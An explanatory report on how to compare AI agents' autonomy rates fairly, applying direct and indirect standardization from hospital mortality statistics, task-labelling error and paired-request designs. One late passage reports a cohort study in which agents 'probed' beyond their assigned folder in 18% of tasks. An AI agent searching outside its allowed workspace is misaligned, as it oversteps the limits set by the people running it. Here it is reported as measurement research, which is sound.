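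A standard mix taken from one product's published data has the same bias, but stronger. For example, the standard could be the shares that Anthropic reports for nine kinds of work in Claude Code. An agent that only edits code would have little or no data for operating software or for analysis and prose, so 30% of the standard mix could fall outside the common support.

The task mix also changes over time, as it did when the share of bug fixes in Claude Code shrank. If a publisher updated the standard mix every month, its standardized rates would again move with the mix. The publisher has to pick one period's mix and keep it, as the WHO has kept the same age structure since 2001, and recalculate the older figures whenever it adopts a new mix.

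Equal weights avoid both problems because they don't depend on anybody's traffic, but they do depend on how the analyst divides work into task types. C trails D by 5 points when quick edits and refactors each count for half. If the analyst splits quick edits into typo fixes and small bug fixes, they become two of the three task types and get 67% of the weight. Assuming that each product's rate is the same on both kinds of quick edit, C would then lead D by 70.0% to 68.3%.

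Long task lists make this worse. Appel and colleagues counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Equal weights would give those ten a combined weight of about 0.3%, so the result would depend mostly on rare tasks. Weighting by pooled traffic also has problems with so many task types. The tasks outside the top ten average about 0.025% of conversations each, or 250 in a million, and each product has only a share of those.

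For someone choosing a product, the best standard mix is the mix of tasks in their own work. A team whose tasks are 30% quick edits and 70% refactors would expect C to work alone on 42.5% of them and D on 55.5%. To calculate this, the team needs only each product's rates for quick edits and refactors, not the makers' weightings. But those rates come from other people's sessions, and a team that reviews every change will see lower ones. It can still reasonably use its own mix to rank the products if it would supervise both equally closely.

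A task mix tailored to one team can't support a public ranking. A publisher could use the mix of pooled traffic from a stated period for each product's headline rate, show an equally weighted rate beside it, and list the rate and number of tasks for every task type below. Readers could then apply their own weights and see which rates are based on only a few tasks.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

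The choice of weights matters as much when comparing two dates. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several measures for the public to follow, including one of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind this R&D Automation Index, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

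The 26% is an average over categories of work, so it could rise because Claude took the lead in more categories or because the categories it already led became a larger share of the work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and organized them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the work, and separate instances of Claude assigned the autonomy levels.

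Mint's account doesn't specify whether each category keeps the same weight from month to month, or whether the weights reflect numbers of tasks, hours of work or something else. Indirect evidence suggests that the list of categories is fixed, though the weights could still vary. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the index goes back to August 2025, almost a year before the records used to draw up the list, so Anthropic probably applied July's categories to the earlier months.

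If Anthropic used July's weights throughout, the index is a directly standardized rate and the whole rise comes from changes within categories. It would measure how far Claude has advanced in the work Anthropic did in July 2026, including any kind of work that barely existed in February because it only became practical with better agents. Those categories would have little or no data in the early months, so the common-support problem applies here too.

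If each month's categories are weighted by their share of that month's work, some of the rise could come from changes in task mix, though probably not most of it. Categories that Claude already led in February accounted for less than 1% of the work. Task mix alone could explain the increase only if those categories had grown to 26% in six months. A mixture of causes is more plausible. Suppose that Claude led none of the work in February, and that the categories it led by August had grown from 16% to 26% of the work. Under Kitagawa's formula, 21 points of the increase would then come from changes within categories and 5 from the mix.

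Anthropic could check this by publishing the August figure with February's weights. The check would have limited precision, because 15,000 tasks across 378 categories average only about 40 per category. Since each category is assigned a level instead of a rate, a few wrong ratings of large categories near the boundary between AL3 and AL4 could also move the index more than a change of weights would.

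## Indirect standardization: comparing with an expected count

Direct standardization needs a reliable autonomy rate for every product on every task type, and five refactors are too few to estimate a product's rate on refactoring reliably. Indirect standardization needs only one set of rates, called the reference rates, which can come from a much larger body of tasks. The analyst applies them to the product's own task mix to calculate how many tasks the agent would have completed alone at those rates, then divides the observed count by this expected count.

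If a product received n(k) tasks of type k, and the reference rate for that type is ρ(k), then

Expected count = Σ n(k) × ρ(k)

Observed-to-expected ratio = observed count / expected count

A ratio of 1.10 means the agent worked alone on 10% more tasks than the reference rates predict for that mix of work. Dividing both counts by the total number of tasks leaves the ratio unchanged and turns it into R / Σ w(k) × ρ(k), where R is the crude rate and w(k) is the share of type k. The product's maker therefore needs to publish only its crude rate and task mix. When the events are deaths, epidemiologists call this ratio the standardized mortality ratio and usually multiply it by 100.

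### A and B against their pooled rates

In the example where A led B on both types of task but trailed overall, the two products combined completed 820 of 1,000 quick edits and 380 of 1,000 large refactors without help. The pooled rates of 82% and 38% can serve as the reference.

| | Expected on quick edits | Expected on refactors | Expected total | Observed total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
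| Product A | 200 × 82% = 164 | 800 × 38% = 304 | 468 | 500 | 1.07 |
| Product B | 800 × 82% = 656 | 200 × 38% = 76 | 732 | 700 | 0.96 |

The ratios put A ahead, in line with its lead on each type of task, although B's crude rate is 20 points higher.

The choice of reference can change the result a great deal. In the data from Yu and colleagues, if the reference is each coding agent's merge rate over all its pull requests, those with a co-author merged 1.05 times as often as expected, and those without one 0.99 times. If the reference is each agent's rate on pull requests without a co-author, the 1.05 becomes about 2.5. Most of Copilot's and Devin's pull requests had a co-author, so using the pooled reference mostly compares that work with itself. A ranking of products has the same problem if one of them supplies most of the reference data, because that product's ratio will be close to 1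 however autonomous it is.

### What each method needs

| | Direct standardization | Indirect standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from each product | Autonomy rate for every task type | Crude rate and task mix |
| Needed from elsewhere | One standard mix | One set of reference rates |
| A type in which the product has no tasks | No result unless the analyst drops the type | No effect |
| A type in which it has very few tasks | Can dominate the error | Little effect |
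| Comparing two products | Valid for the chosen mix | Valid only under conditions that often fail |

The advantage of indirect standardization is that companies are more likely to publish a task mix and a total than a breakdown of the total by task type. Anthropic, for instance, has published Claude Code's mix of nine kinds of work but no auto-approval rate for any of them. The method doesn't greatly reduce the number of published figures needed, since a mix of nine task types is as long as a list of nine rates.

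Empty categories also distort directly standardized death rates for hospitals. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give an example of two hospitals, A and B. Hospital A admits no children, and its death rates for adults and for the elderly are 20% higher than B's. If the analyst leaves children out of A's sum, A's standardized rate is 12 deaths per 100 admissions and B's is 15, so the worse hospital looks better. Rescaling A's weights to add up to 1 raises its rate to 16, which still understates the difference. With B's rates as the reference, the indirect method gives A a ratio of exactly 1.20, whatever its mix of adults and elderly patients.

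The same researchers examined about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model with over 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had no patients in some combinations, and those combinations often accounted for more than a fifth of the standard weight.

The indirect method is also steadier when a category is small rather than empty. Suppose the agent in the product with only 5 refactors completed 2 of them alone, along with 896 of its 995 quick edits. Reference rates of 82% for quick edits and 38% for refactors give an expected count of about 818 and a ratio of 1.10. One more refactor completed alone would raise the ratio by about 0.001, but it would raise a directly standardized rate with equal weights by 10 points. The ratio would be 1.10 whether the agent completed none of the refactors alone or all five. It is this steady because it reflects almost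 only quick edits, so someone choosing a tool for refactoring would learn nothing from it.

According to *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, direct standardization estimates how a hospital would do with a common set of patients, including some it is unlikely to treat, while indirect standardization measures how it does with its own patients.

### Identical products with different ratios

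Each product's ratio is weighted by its own task mix, so the ratios of two products aren't strictly comparable. Suppose the reference rates are 80% for quick edits and 20% for refactors. Products E and F are both autonomous on 80% of quick edits and 40% of refactors, but E receives mostly quick edits and F mostly refactors. Product G has the same mix as E and is more autonomous than E and F on both types of task.

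| | Share of quick edits | Rate on quick edits | Rate on refactors | Observed per 100 tasks | Expected per 100 tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product E | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76 | 74 | 1.03 |
| Product F | 10% | 80% | 40% | 44 | 26 | 1.69 |
| Product G | 90% | 92% | 42% | 87 | 74 | 1.18 |

Indirect standardization makes F appear far more autonomous than E, although the two would tie under direct standardization with any standard mix. It also ranks F above G, even though G leads F by 12 points on quick edits and 2 points on refactors. The adjustment has therefore produced the kind of reversal it was meant to remove.

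The formula can be rearranged to show where this comes from:

Ratio = Σ v(k) × [r(k) / ρ(k)]

Here v(k) is the share of the product's expected count that comes from type k. E and F both match the reference on quick edits (a ratio of 1) and double it on refactors (a ratio of 2). Refactors account for 2 of E's 74 expected tasks but 18 of F's 26, so E's average ratio is close to 1 and F's is much closer to 2.

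Two ratios are fully comparable if each product's rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates, because if r(k) = c × ρ(k) for every type, the ratio is c under any mix. The hospital without children met this condition because its rates were 1.2 times the reference for every kind of patient it treated. Ratios are also comparable if the products have the same mix, but then the crude rates already rank them correctly.

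A and B don't meet the condition, since A's rates are 1.10 and 1.05 times the reference and B's are 0.98 and 0.79 times. Their order is still reliable, because a product's ratio always lies between its lowest and highest multiples, and A's lowest is above B's highest. The size of the gap is less reliable, because B's ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.96 if it had A's task mix. These checks require each product's rates by task type, and an analyst who has those can use direct standardization.

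Following a single product over time avoids some of the difficulty, since its task mix may change slowly. *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care*, an Australian review, suggests that these ratios may be better suited to tracking one hospital over time than to comparing hospitals. A changing mix can still move the ratio. If 17 percentage points of E's work moved from quick edits to refactors, about as much as Claude Code's mix shifted in seven months, its ratio would rise from 1.03 to 1.08 with no change in how people supervised it.

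### The ceiling at 100%

An autonomy rate can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible ratio depends on the task mix. E and G have an expected rate of 74%, so with that mix they could score at most 100/74 = 1.35, even if they worked alone on every task. F, whose maximum is 3.85, already scores 1.69, so G could never overtake it by becoming more autonomous. Hospital death rates seldom come near the 100% limit, because in-hospital mortality is typically about 5%, as Nicholl and colleagues note.

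Counting the tasks in which a person took part gives a different picture.

| | Observed with a person, per 100 tasks | Expected with a person, per 100 tasks | Ratio for human involvement | Ratio for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product E | 24 | 26 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Product F | 56 | 74 | 0.76 | 1.69 |
| Product G | 13 | 26 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

G needs a person half as often as expected and F about three quarters as often, so G now ranks first. The tasks are the same, and only the outcome being counted has changed. E and F still don't tie. In general, the two kinds of ratio can't both be strictly comparable unless the products' rates match the reference rates. If r(k) = a × ρ(k) and 1 − r(k) = b × [1 − ρ(k)] for types with different reference rates, a and b must both equal 1. A publisher of such ratios should calculate both and withhold a ranking where they order the products differently.

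### Rankings of hospitals

The same question of comparability arises for league tables of hospital mortality ratios, which Dr Foster Intelligence has published in England since 2001 and which other countries also have. Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, studied 4,393 adults who had coronary bypass surgery at 14 Massachusetts hospitals in 2003. They checked whether the hospitals had similar patients by using propensity scores, which estimate from a patient's characteristics how likely that patient was to be treated at a given hospital. Each hospital's patients overlapped enough with those of all the others combined to allow a comparison, but the patients of some pairs of hospitals did not.

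They concluded that an indirectly standardized result measures a hospital against what an average provider would achieve with the same patients, and that it shouldn't be used to compare two hospitals directly unless their patients are reasonably alike. For agents, A's 1.07 means that A worked alone on 7% more of its own tasks than the reference products would have. Comparing it with B's 0.96 requires evidence that their tasks overlap.

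The effect in practice depends on how much the mixes differ. Nicholl and colleagues constructed two hospitals with the same death rate in each risk group, but 40% of one hospital's patients and 30% of the other's were high-risk. Their mortality ratios were 105 and 112. The distortion was smaller in real data from nine centres with 18,668 emergency admissions. The ratios there differed by no more than 0.03 from those of a directly standardized alternative, and the standard errors were similar. The researchers caution that their hospitals had similar patients and that the bias grows as patients differ more. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) found that the methods gave much the same results for Dutch hospitals in practice, but that hospitals providing equal care could get different ratios if their patients differed.

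Coding agents are probably like the hospitals in this respect, because their mixes of broad task types differed only moderately in the 2025 GitHub data.

Nicholl and colleagues tested an alternative that combines features of both methods. It fits one model to all patients to predict each person's risk of dying, sorts patients into bands of similar risk, and directly standardizes over the bands. Ten bands ranked the 146 hospitals almost the same way as 25 did, with a rank correlation of 0.998. With so few bands, hardly any are empty. For agents, the bands would group tasks by the predicted chance that an agent works on them alone. This requires records of individual tasks, so only the companies, or an auditor with access to several companies' logs, could do it.

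### When adjustment makes the comparison worse

Adjusting for case mix can also add bias when it wrongly assumes that a risk factor has the same relation to the outcome in every group. Nicholl (2007), in *Case‐mix adjustment in non‐randomised observational evaluations*, called this mistake the constant risk fallacy. If a label such as "emergency" or "complex" is applied to different kinds of cases in different places, the expected count is wrong, and the adjusted comparison may mislead more than the crude one.

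*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two invented hospitals. Each has 7,000 patients, equally ill, and 1,500 deaths. The first records all its patients' other illnesses, while the second leaves many out, so its patients look healthier than they are. The expected number of deaths is therefore 1,500 at the first hospital and 743 at the second, which gives standardised mortality ratios of 100 and 202. Comparing the crude death counts would have been fair, but the adjustment makes the second hospital look twice as deadly.

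They then looked for the problem in four real hospitals in the West Midlands, whose published ratios ranged from 88 to 143. The ratios came from a method developed by the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London. The researchers tested whether each risk factor's relation to death differed between the hospitals and the national model.

Sex and deprivation passed, and age differed only slightly. The comorbidity index, a score for a patient's other illnesses, differed in the first two years. The hospital with the lowest ratio had the highest average score and recorded the most diagnoses per admission, but its death rate, lengths of stay and share of emergencies didn't suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses, the differences shrank.

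Emergency admission was a larger problem. Depending on the hospital and year, the odds of death for emergency patients were 38% to 355% higher than the model predicted. Hospitals also used the category differently, and the share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. Of these patients, 46 per 1,000 died, compared with 107 per 1,000 of those who stayed longer. A hospital that admits many mild cases as emergencies is therefore credited with treating sicker patients than it has. Mohammed and colleagues called both variables unsafe and judged claims that the ratios reflect quality of care "less than credible".

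Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, defended the method, which their unit had developed. They accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but argued that what matters is the size of the effect, and that the example of 100 against 202 is extreme and artificial. That criticism is fair, because the example shows only that a large distortion is possible. The emergency figures are harder to dismiss because they come from real admissions, though they cover only four hospitals in one region. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if some hospitals treated emergency patients worse, and that no statistical test can separate the two explanations.

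These ratios remained in use despite the criticism. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* reports that a national steering group formed in 2010 to agree on a method. The index that England adopted is still an observed-to-expected ratio, and according to Nicholl and colleagues, its model includes both the comorbidity index and the mode of admission.

Mohammed and colleagues suggest spotting risky variables by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age wouldn't change, but the comorbidity score might. For agents, task type could fail this test when each company labels its own tasks. Suppose B's maker classified 200 of B's 800 quick edits as large refactors, while the way people used the product and the reference rates of 82% and 38% stayed the same. B's expected count would fall from 732 to 644, and its ratio would rise from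 0.96 to 1.09, above A's 1.07.

### What outsiders can calculate now

An outsider can't yet calculate an observed-to-expected ratio for the autonomy of rival agents from the published figures. Amplifying publishes neither task mixes nor reference rates by task type for the products it ranks. For tool calls on its API, Anthropic's post gives an overall autonomy rate of 27% and separate rates for the simplest and most complex tasks, but not the number of calls at each level of complexity.

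An outsider can do more with the data behind the Economic Index. For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic calculated the automated share expected from each country's task mix. Dividing a country's actual share by this expected share would give the ratio.

The same approach would work for the API, with Claude.ai as the reference. If API customers brought the same tasks as chat users, the ratio would be about 1.8, because the directive share is 58% on the API and 33% on Claude.ai. A ratio near 1 would mean that API customers mostly bring tasks that chat users also hand over. The direct comparison covered only 258 tasks because it needed a full breakdown of collaboration patterns for both services. The indirect one needs that breakdown only for Claude.ai, plus the API's task shares and overall directive share, so it can cover at least as many tasks and probably more. Missing values would need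 careful treatment, since Anthropic sets patterns hidden for privacy to 0% in one of its charts, and doing the same in the reference rates would lower the expected share and inflate the ratio.

Indirect standardization would become usable for coding agents if Anthropic also published the share of Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval for each of the nine kinds of work. Outsiders could use those nine rates to estimate how much the change in task mix alone should have moved Claude Code's auto-approval rate between October 2025 and April 2026. If a rival sorted its sessions the same way and published the share in each kind of work and one overall auto-approval rate, anyone could use Claude Code's rates as a reference to calculate whether the rival's users turn on auto-approval more often than Claude Code's users would for the same work. Two rivals could each be compared with Claude Code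 this way, but comparing them with each other would require similar task mixes or their own rates for each kind of work.

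## Sorting tasks into types that mean the same across products

Suppose a rival published its auto-approval rate for each of Claude Code's nine kinds of work. Comparing the two products' rates would be fair only if both companies used the same rule to sort tasks, for example to separate fixing code from writing it. Direct and indirect standardization both take the task types as given, so if one label covers different work in different products, the adjusted rates will differ even when people supervise the same work equally closely.

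Researchers mostly sort AI work by a list of occupational tasks, by the categories programmers use for code changes, or by a language model's rating of complexity.

### Occupational task lists

O*NET describes work at four levels of detail, from 37 generalized activities through 332 intermediate and 2,087 detailed ones to 18,796 task statements. Anthropic's Economic Index uses the task statements. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to match each of a million Claude.ai conversations to its most relevant task. The tasks were arranged in a tree, and Claude chose a branch at each level until it reached a single task. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which sorts tools that agents can call, takes a similar approach because the full list doesn't fit in a model's context window. With this method, a wrong choice near the top of the tree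 can't be corrected at lower levels.

*Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, measured how reliable such labels are. GPT-4o labelled the intermediate activities in each conversation, and people labelled 195 conversations for comparison. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between the model and people.

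Raw agreement was well over 90%, but this is a weak test because almost every activity is absent from any one conversation. If two raters each ticked 1% of the activities at random, they would agree on 98% of all activities. When ticks are that rare, a kappa of 0.40 means a second rater would confirm only about 41% of the first rater's ticks. The study attributes the moderate kappa values to unclear boundaries between activities and adds that many cases have no clear right answer.

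Companies also report AI use at different levels of O*NET. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic reports task statements and Microsoft reports intermediate activities, while OpenAI sorts conversations into intermediate activities but publishes the generalized ones. Comparing all three from published figures would therefore require using the 37 generalized activities, which are the broadest and include "Getting Information".

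The rules for assigning labels also differ. Handa and colleagues looked for the single best task for each conversation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* gave a model a brief summary and three candidate tasks, and told it to keep every candidate whose core skill overlapped with the conversation. Under that rule a conversation can belong to several types, so the shares no longer add up to 1 and the identity for crude rates doesn't apply.

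Using one label per conversation leaves out tasks, and it probably leaves out more for agents than for chat. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two products from Perplexity, an AI search company. Search answers questions, and Computer is an agent that can browse, run code and create files. A model listed every O*NET task statement that each request involved, averaging 3.81 for Computer and 2.38 for Search. A single label would therefore cover roughly a quarter of the tasks in a typical Computer request and two fifths of those in a Search request. Handa and colleagues got very similar results when they allowed several tasks per conversation instead of one, but they studied a chat service.

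The list is also static, so it has no entries for kinds of work that AI creates, and it doesn't record how large a task is. Appel and colleagues point out that the same O*NET debugging task could mean fixing a small error in a function or refactoring an entire codebase.

### Commit categories

Many projects label their commits using Conventional Commits, which requires "feat" for new features and "fix" for bug fixes, and leaves other labels to the project. *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives the usual definition of a refactor as a change that neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature, so a refactor can be any size.

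In *ComBeautify*, Raj, Tandon and colleagues (2026) examined over 20 million commits from 6,500 open-source repositories and found more than 215,000 distinct commit labels. To see how developers label the same job, they searched the commit messages for two common jobs, resolving merge conflicts (where two people's changes clash) and updating dependencies (the outside software a project relies on).

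| Label chosen by developers | Merge conflicts | Dependency updates |
|---|---|---|
| chore (routine maintenance) | 428 | 46,850 |
| fix | 413 | 17,462 |
| build | 30 | 5,072 |
| feat | 546 | 731 |
| refactor | 92 | 131 |

About two thirds of these dependency updates are labeled chores and a quarter are labeled fixes. Raj and colleagues found that a label's meaning tends to be consistent within a project but can vary a lot between projects. If one agent's users work mainly in projects that label dependency updates "fix", that agent's fixes will include a lot of routine work that people may hardly check.

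Using one language model to label every product's changes removes these differences in local habits but adds labelling errors. *CommitSuite* (2026) tested six language models and an earlier classifier on ten categories. They often confused build system changes, automated test pipeline changes and routine maintenance with one another, and they frequently mislabelled fixes, style changes and performance improvements as refactors.

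Raj and colleagues report a best accuracy of 95.25%, on 2,000 commits selected by hand. On twenty popular repositories, definitions written for all projects did much worse than a model trained on each project's own history. But such training is a drawback for comparing products, because the model learns the local meanings that must be removed to compare them.

Some disagreements come from the labeling rules, so better classifiers wouldn't resolve them. A commit gets one label even when it does several things. As *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) explains, the categories also mix purposes, such as fix and refactor, with the parts of a project that a change affects, such as tests and documentation. A repair to a broken test pipeline could get either kind of label. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, counts any commit that repairs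 a genuine bug as a fix, even if most of the commit is a refactor. A study that labeled commits by the bulk of the change would count the same commit as a refactor.

The accuracy of the AIDev labels depends on the accuracy of the pull requests' own descriptions, and Li and colleagues list how well those descriptions match the code as an open question. If one product describes its changes less accurately than another, its labels will contain more errors.

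### Complexity ratings by a language model

Complexity ratings could measure the size of a task, which the other two methods do not. Claude rated tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and it has also estimated how long a competent professional would need to do a task without AI. Appel and colleagues introduced this time estimate along with other ratings of whole transcripts. They checked the new ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts, and used internal and synthetic examples for the API.

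The researchers claim only that the ratings are "directionally accurate" and warn against treating any of them as exact. Such ratings can show that one group of tasks is harder than another, but they don't establish that a two-hour estimate means the same thing in two products. The average estimate was 3.1 hours for Claude.ai and 1.7 hours for the API. The work itself may differ, but the Claude.ai records are whole conversations, while the API records are single exchanges, sometimes from the middle of a session, so a three-hour job that a program splits into ten requests will appear in the data as ten small jobs.

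### The hidden mix within a type

A's lead over B on refactors could come entirely from A having a larger share of single-file ones. Standardization can't remove this false gap if the data don't record size. Suppose that products H and K are both autonomous on 60% of small refactors and 20% of large ones, but the data record only "refactor". Whichever product has the larger share of small refactors will appear more autonomous, even after standardization.

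| | Small refactors | Large refactors | Autonomy rate on "refactor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product H | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% |
| Product K | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% |

K appears to lead by 20 points, although the two products behave identically on refactors of either size. Direct standardization gives "refactor" the same weight for both products, so it keeps the gap. If refactors make up half of the standard mix and the products tie on everything else, K's adjusted rate will be 10 points higher. Indirect standardization also keeps the gap. With a reference rate of 40% for refactors, H's observed-to-expected ratio is 0.75 and K's is 1.25.

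Adding task types helps only if the new types separate small refactors from large ones. Dividing refactors by programming language into ten types would leave the 20 points unchanged if each product's mix of small and large refactors were the same in every language.

The false gap can't exceed the difference between the two underlying rates. On Anthropic's API measure, the rates for the simplest and the most complex tasks are 20 points apart, so the mixes of H and K would create a gap of only 10 points. That gap would favour H, which has the harder work.

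### What labelling errors do to an adjusted rate

Random error means the model mislabels the same share of tasks in every type and product, whether or not the agent worked alone. The table shows its effect on the standardized rates of products A and B from the reversal example, where A leads by 10 points on each type but trails by 20 overall. The rates weight quick edits and refactors equally.

| Share of tasks with the wrong label | Product A | Product B | A's lead |
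|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 55% | +10 |
| 5% | 61% | 59% | +2 |
| 10% | 58% | 62% | −4 |
| 20% | 54% | 66% | −12 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | −20 |

Random labeling errors move the adjusted result back towards the crude one. With 10% of labels wrong, A's "quick edits" group contains 180 real quick edits and 80 refactors, because A has so many refactors. The agent's rate on this group is 75% instead of 90%. When half of the labels are wrong, both groups contain the same mix of tasks, so each group's rate equals the crude rate.

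Even small labeling errors matter when the task mixes are this different. If 5% of labels were wrong, which is about the error rate implied by the best accuracy Raj and colleagues report, A's lead would shrink from 10 points to 2, and an error rate of about 6.5% would erase it.

An analyst who knows the error rate e can undo the damage. With two types,

True number of quick edits = [(1 − e) × labelled quick edits − e × labelled refactors] / (1 − 2e)

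With an error rate of 10%, product A has 260 tasks labelled as quick edits and 740 labelled as refactors. The formula gives (0.9 × 260 − 0.1 × 740) / 0.8 = 200 quick edits, which is the correct number. The agent completed 194 tasks in the first group and 306 in the second alone, and the same formula gives 180 quick edits completed alone. That is 90% of 200, which is the true rate. To estimate the error rate, people have to label a sample of tasks by hand, which works poorly for categories like O*NET's because people often disagree about the right label.

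Errors that differ by product are more dangerous because they can push the result in either direction. Relabelling 200 of B's 800 quick edits as large refactors raised B's observed-to-expected ratio above A's. It would also raise B's directly standardized rate from 55% to 67.5%, above A's 65%, because B would then have 400 refactors, of which the agent completed 220 (55%) alone.

The model that sorts tasks into types may make more errors on one product than on another, even when no one intends to mislead. It may be given whole conversations for one product and single exchanges for the other, or one product's users may work in projects with unusual labelling habits. The hand-checked sample therefore has to cover each product separately, even if the same model sorts the tasks for all of them.

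### Rating size before or after the work

Logs make it easy to measure a task's size by how many steps the agent took, how long it ran or how many lines it changed, but all of these depend partly on the agent.

Suppose products M and N receive the same tasks, half easy and half hard, and both are autonomous on 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. M takes 10 steps on an easy task and 40 on a hard one. N tests its work more often and takes 25 and 60. If the analyst calls any task with more than 20 steps "large", only M's hard tasks are large, but all of N's are. The autonomy rate on large tasks is then 40% for M and 60% for N. Since N has no small tasks, the adjustment can compare the products only on large ones. It gives N a 20-point lead, even though both crude rates were 60% and there was no difference to correct.

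Supervision can also change a task's measured size. If a user stops an agent after five steps, the task counts as small however difficult it was. Small tasks would then include many interrupted ones, and autonomy would appear to rise with size even if it didn't. Steps, run time and lines changed can all be mediators, meaning variables that the product itself changes.

The Perplexity study used two methods to estimate how long a person with only Search would need for the same tasks. The first added up an assumed time for each of the agent's actions, such as 15 minutes for writing a new file and 5 for a terminal command. In the second, a language model estimated the time from the user's query alone. The averages were similar, at 269 and 227 minutes, but the results for individual subject areas differed much more. For programming, the first method gave 596 minutes, while the savings reported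 for the second imply about 260. For science, the first method's estimate was about 30% lower than the second's. Whether programming tasks count as unusually large therefore depends on the method.

The first request is a safer basis for rating task size because later messages respond to what the product has done. When people gave Perplexity's two products nearly the same first request, they typed a median of 652 characters over a whole Computer session and 448 over a Search session. *Working with AI* and *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which studies Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, classify the user's goal separately from the AI's actions. Labels based on the goal are better for comparing autonomy.

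A request can still leave the size of the job unclear. "Fix the login bug" could take one line or a redesign, and nobody can tell which without looking at the code. Giving the model the code as it stood before the agent started would help, as long as it isn't also given the result.

### Pairing the same request from the same user

Another approach is to compare products on the same tasks, which makes task types unnecessary. Perplexity could do this because some people sent the same request to both Search and Computer. The study sampled 100,000 users who were active on both between 27 February and 27 May 2026. It converted the first query of each session into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then paired each Computer query with the same user's most similar Search query. It kept pairs with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and sampled 10,000 of them, which came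 from 8,357 users.

Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. Neither a different mix of requests nor different users can explain a gap that large.

Run time isn't an autonomy rate, however, and other measures from the same pairs suggest that Search is more autonomous. Computer paused to ask the user for something, most often approval, in 38% of sessions, and Search did so in 0.8%. If autonomy is the share of sessions without a pause, it was 62% for Computer and 99.2% for Search. Users stopped Computer and Search about equally often, in 3.7% and 3.4% of sessions. Pairing removes the effect of task mix, but the analyst still has to choose what counts as human involvement.

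The study also included a Computer session only if the agent used at least one tool that takes an action, such as running code or creating a file, on the grounds that other sessions resemble Search. This excludes short runs from Computer's average but not from Search's. The effect is probably too small to change the conclusion. Even if the filter removed half of Computer's sessions, and each was as short as a Search session, the average over all Computer sessions would still be about 13 minutes, or 24 times Search's.

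The larger limitation is coverage, because the method can use only requests that people made to both products. In a separate sample, 23% of Computer requests involved an O*NET task that never appeared in the same users' Search requests, and the study cautions that its estimates may not apply to work without a close Search equivalent. People may also repeat a request for reasons such as a disappointing first answer, and identically worded requests can refer to different files.

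The method is hard to apply to rival companies' products, since neither company sees what its users ask the other's product to do. An employer whose developers use two coding agents could apply it to its own logs.

### Giving every agent the same tasks

Researchers can also assign the tasks themselves. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) proposes studying agents with a cohort design, in which epidemiologists follow a defined group over time and record behaviour and later outcomes. The proposal is based on the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 118,539 women to examine smoking and stroke, among other things. Here the cohort members are agents, and the language model each agent runs on is treated as the equivalent of its genes.

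In one study, 200 agents built on nine models each did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, in a closed test environment. A second cohort of 106 agents did 20 tasks. Because every agent had the same task mix, comparisons between agents or between models have no composition effect.

In the first cohort, Jiang and Colditz recorded "probing" (going beyond the assigned folder, for example by searching the rest of the system) in 18% of tasks. In the second, they recorded a wrong or missing answer in 30%. These outcomes are not autonomy rates, and they don't rank the models.

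The scoring was far more reliable than the task labels described above because it applied fixed rules to logged commands. A separate language model's scores for probing matched the rule-based scores on 98.4% of tasks (kappa 0.95), and a human reviewer agreed with the rule-based scores on all 50 tasks in a random sample. An autonomy rate based on logged events, such as approvals and interruptions, could probably be scored just as reliably.

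When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Probing was concentrated in 72 of the 200 agents, which probed in about 9 of their 18 tasks on average. Repeated tasks from one agent therefore add much less information than the same number of tasks from different agents. With about 22 agents per model on average, a comparison of models would reveal only large differences.

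The fixed task order makes it hard to study change over time. Agents opened unneeded files in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve. The drop could be an effect of accumulated work, or the later tasks may have given agents less reason to look around. Giving different agents the tasks in different orders would separate the two explanations.

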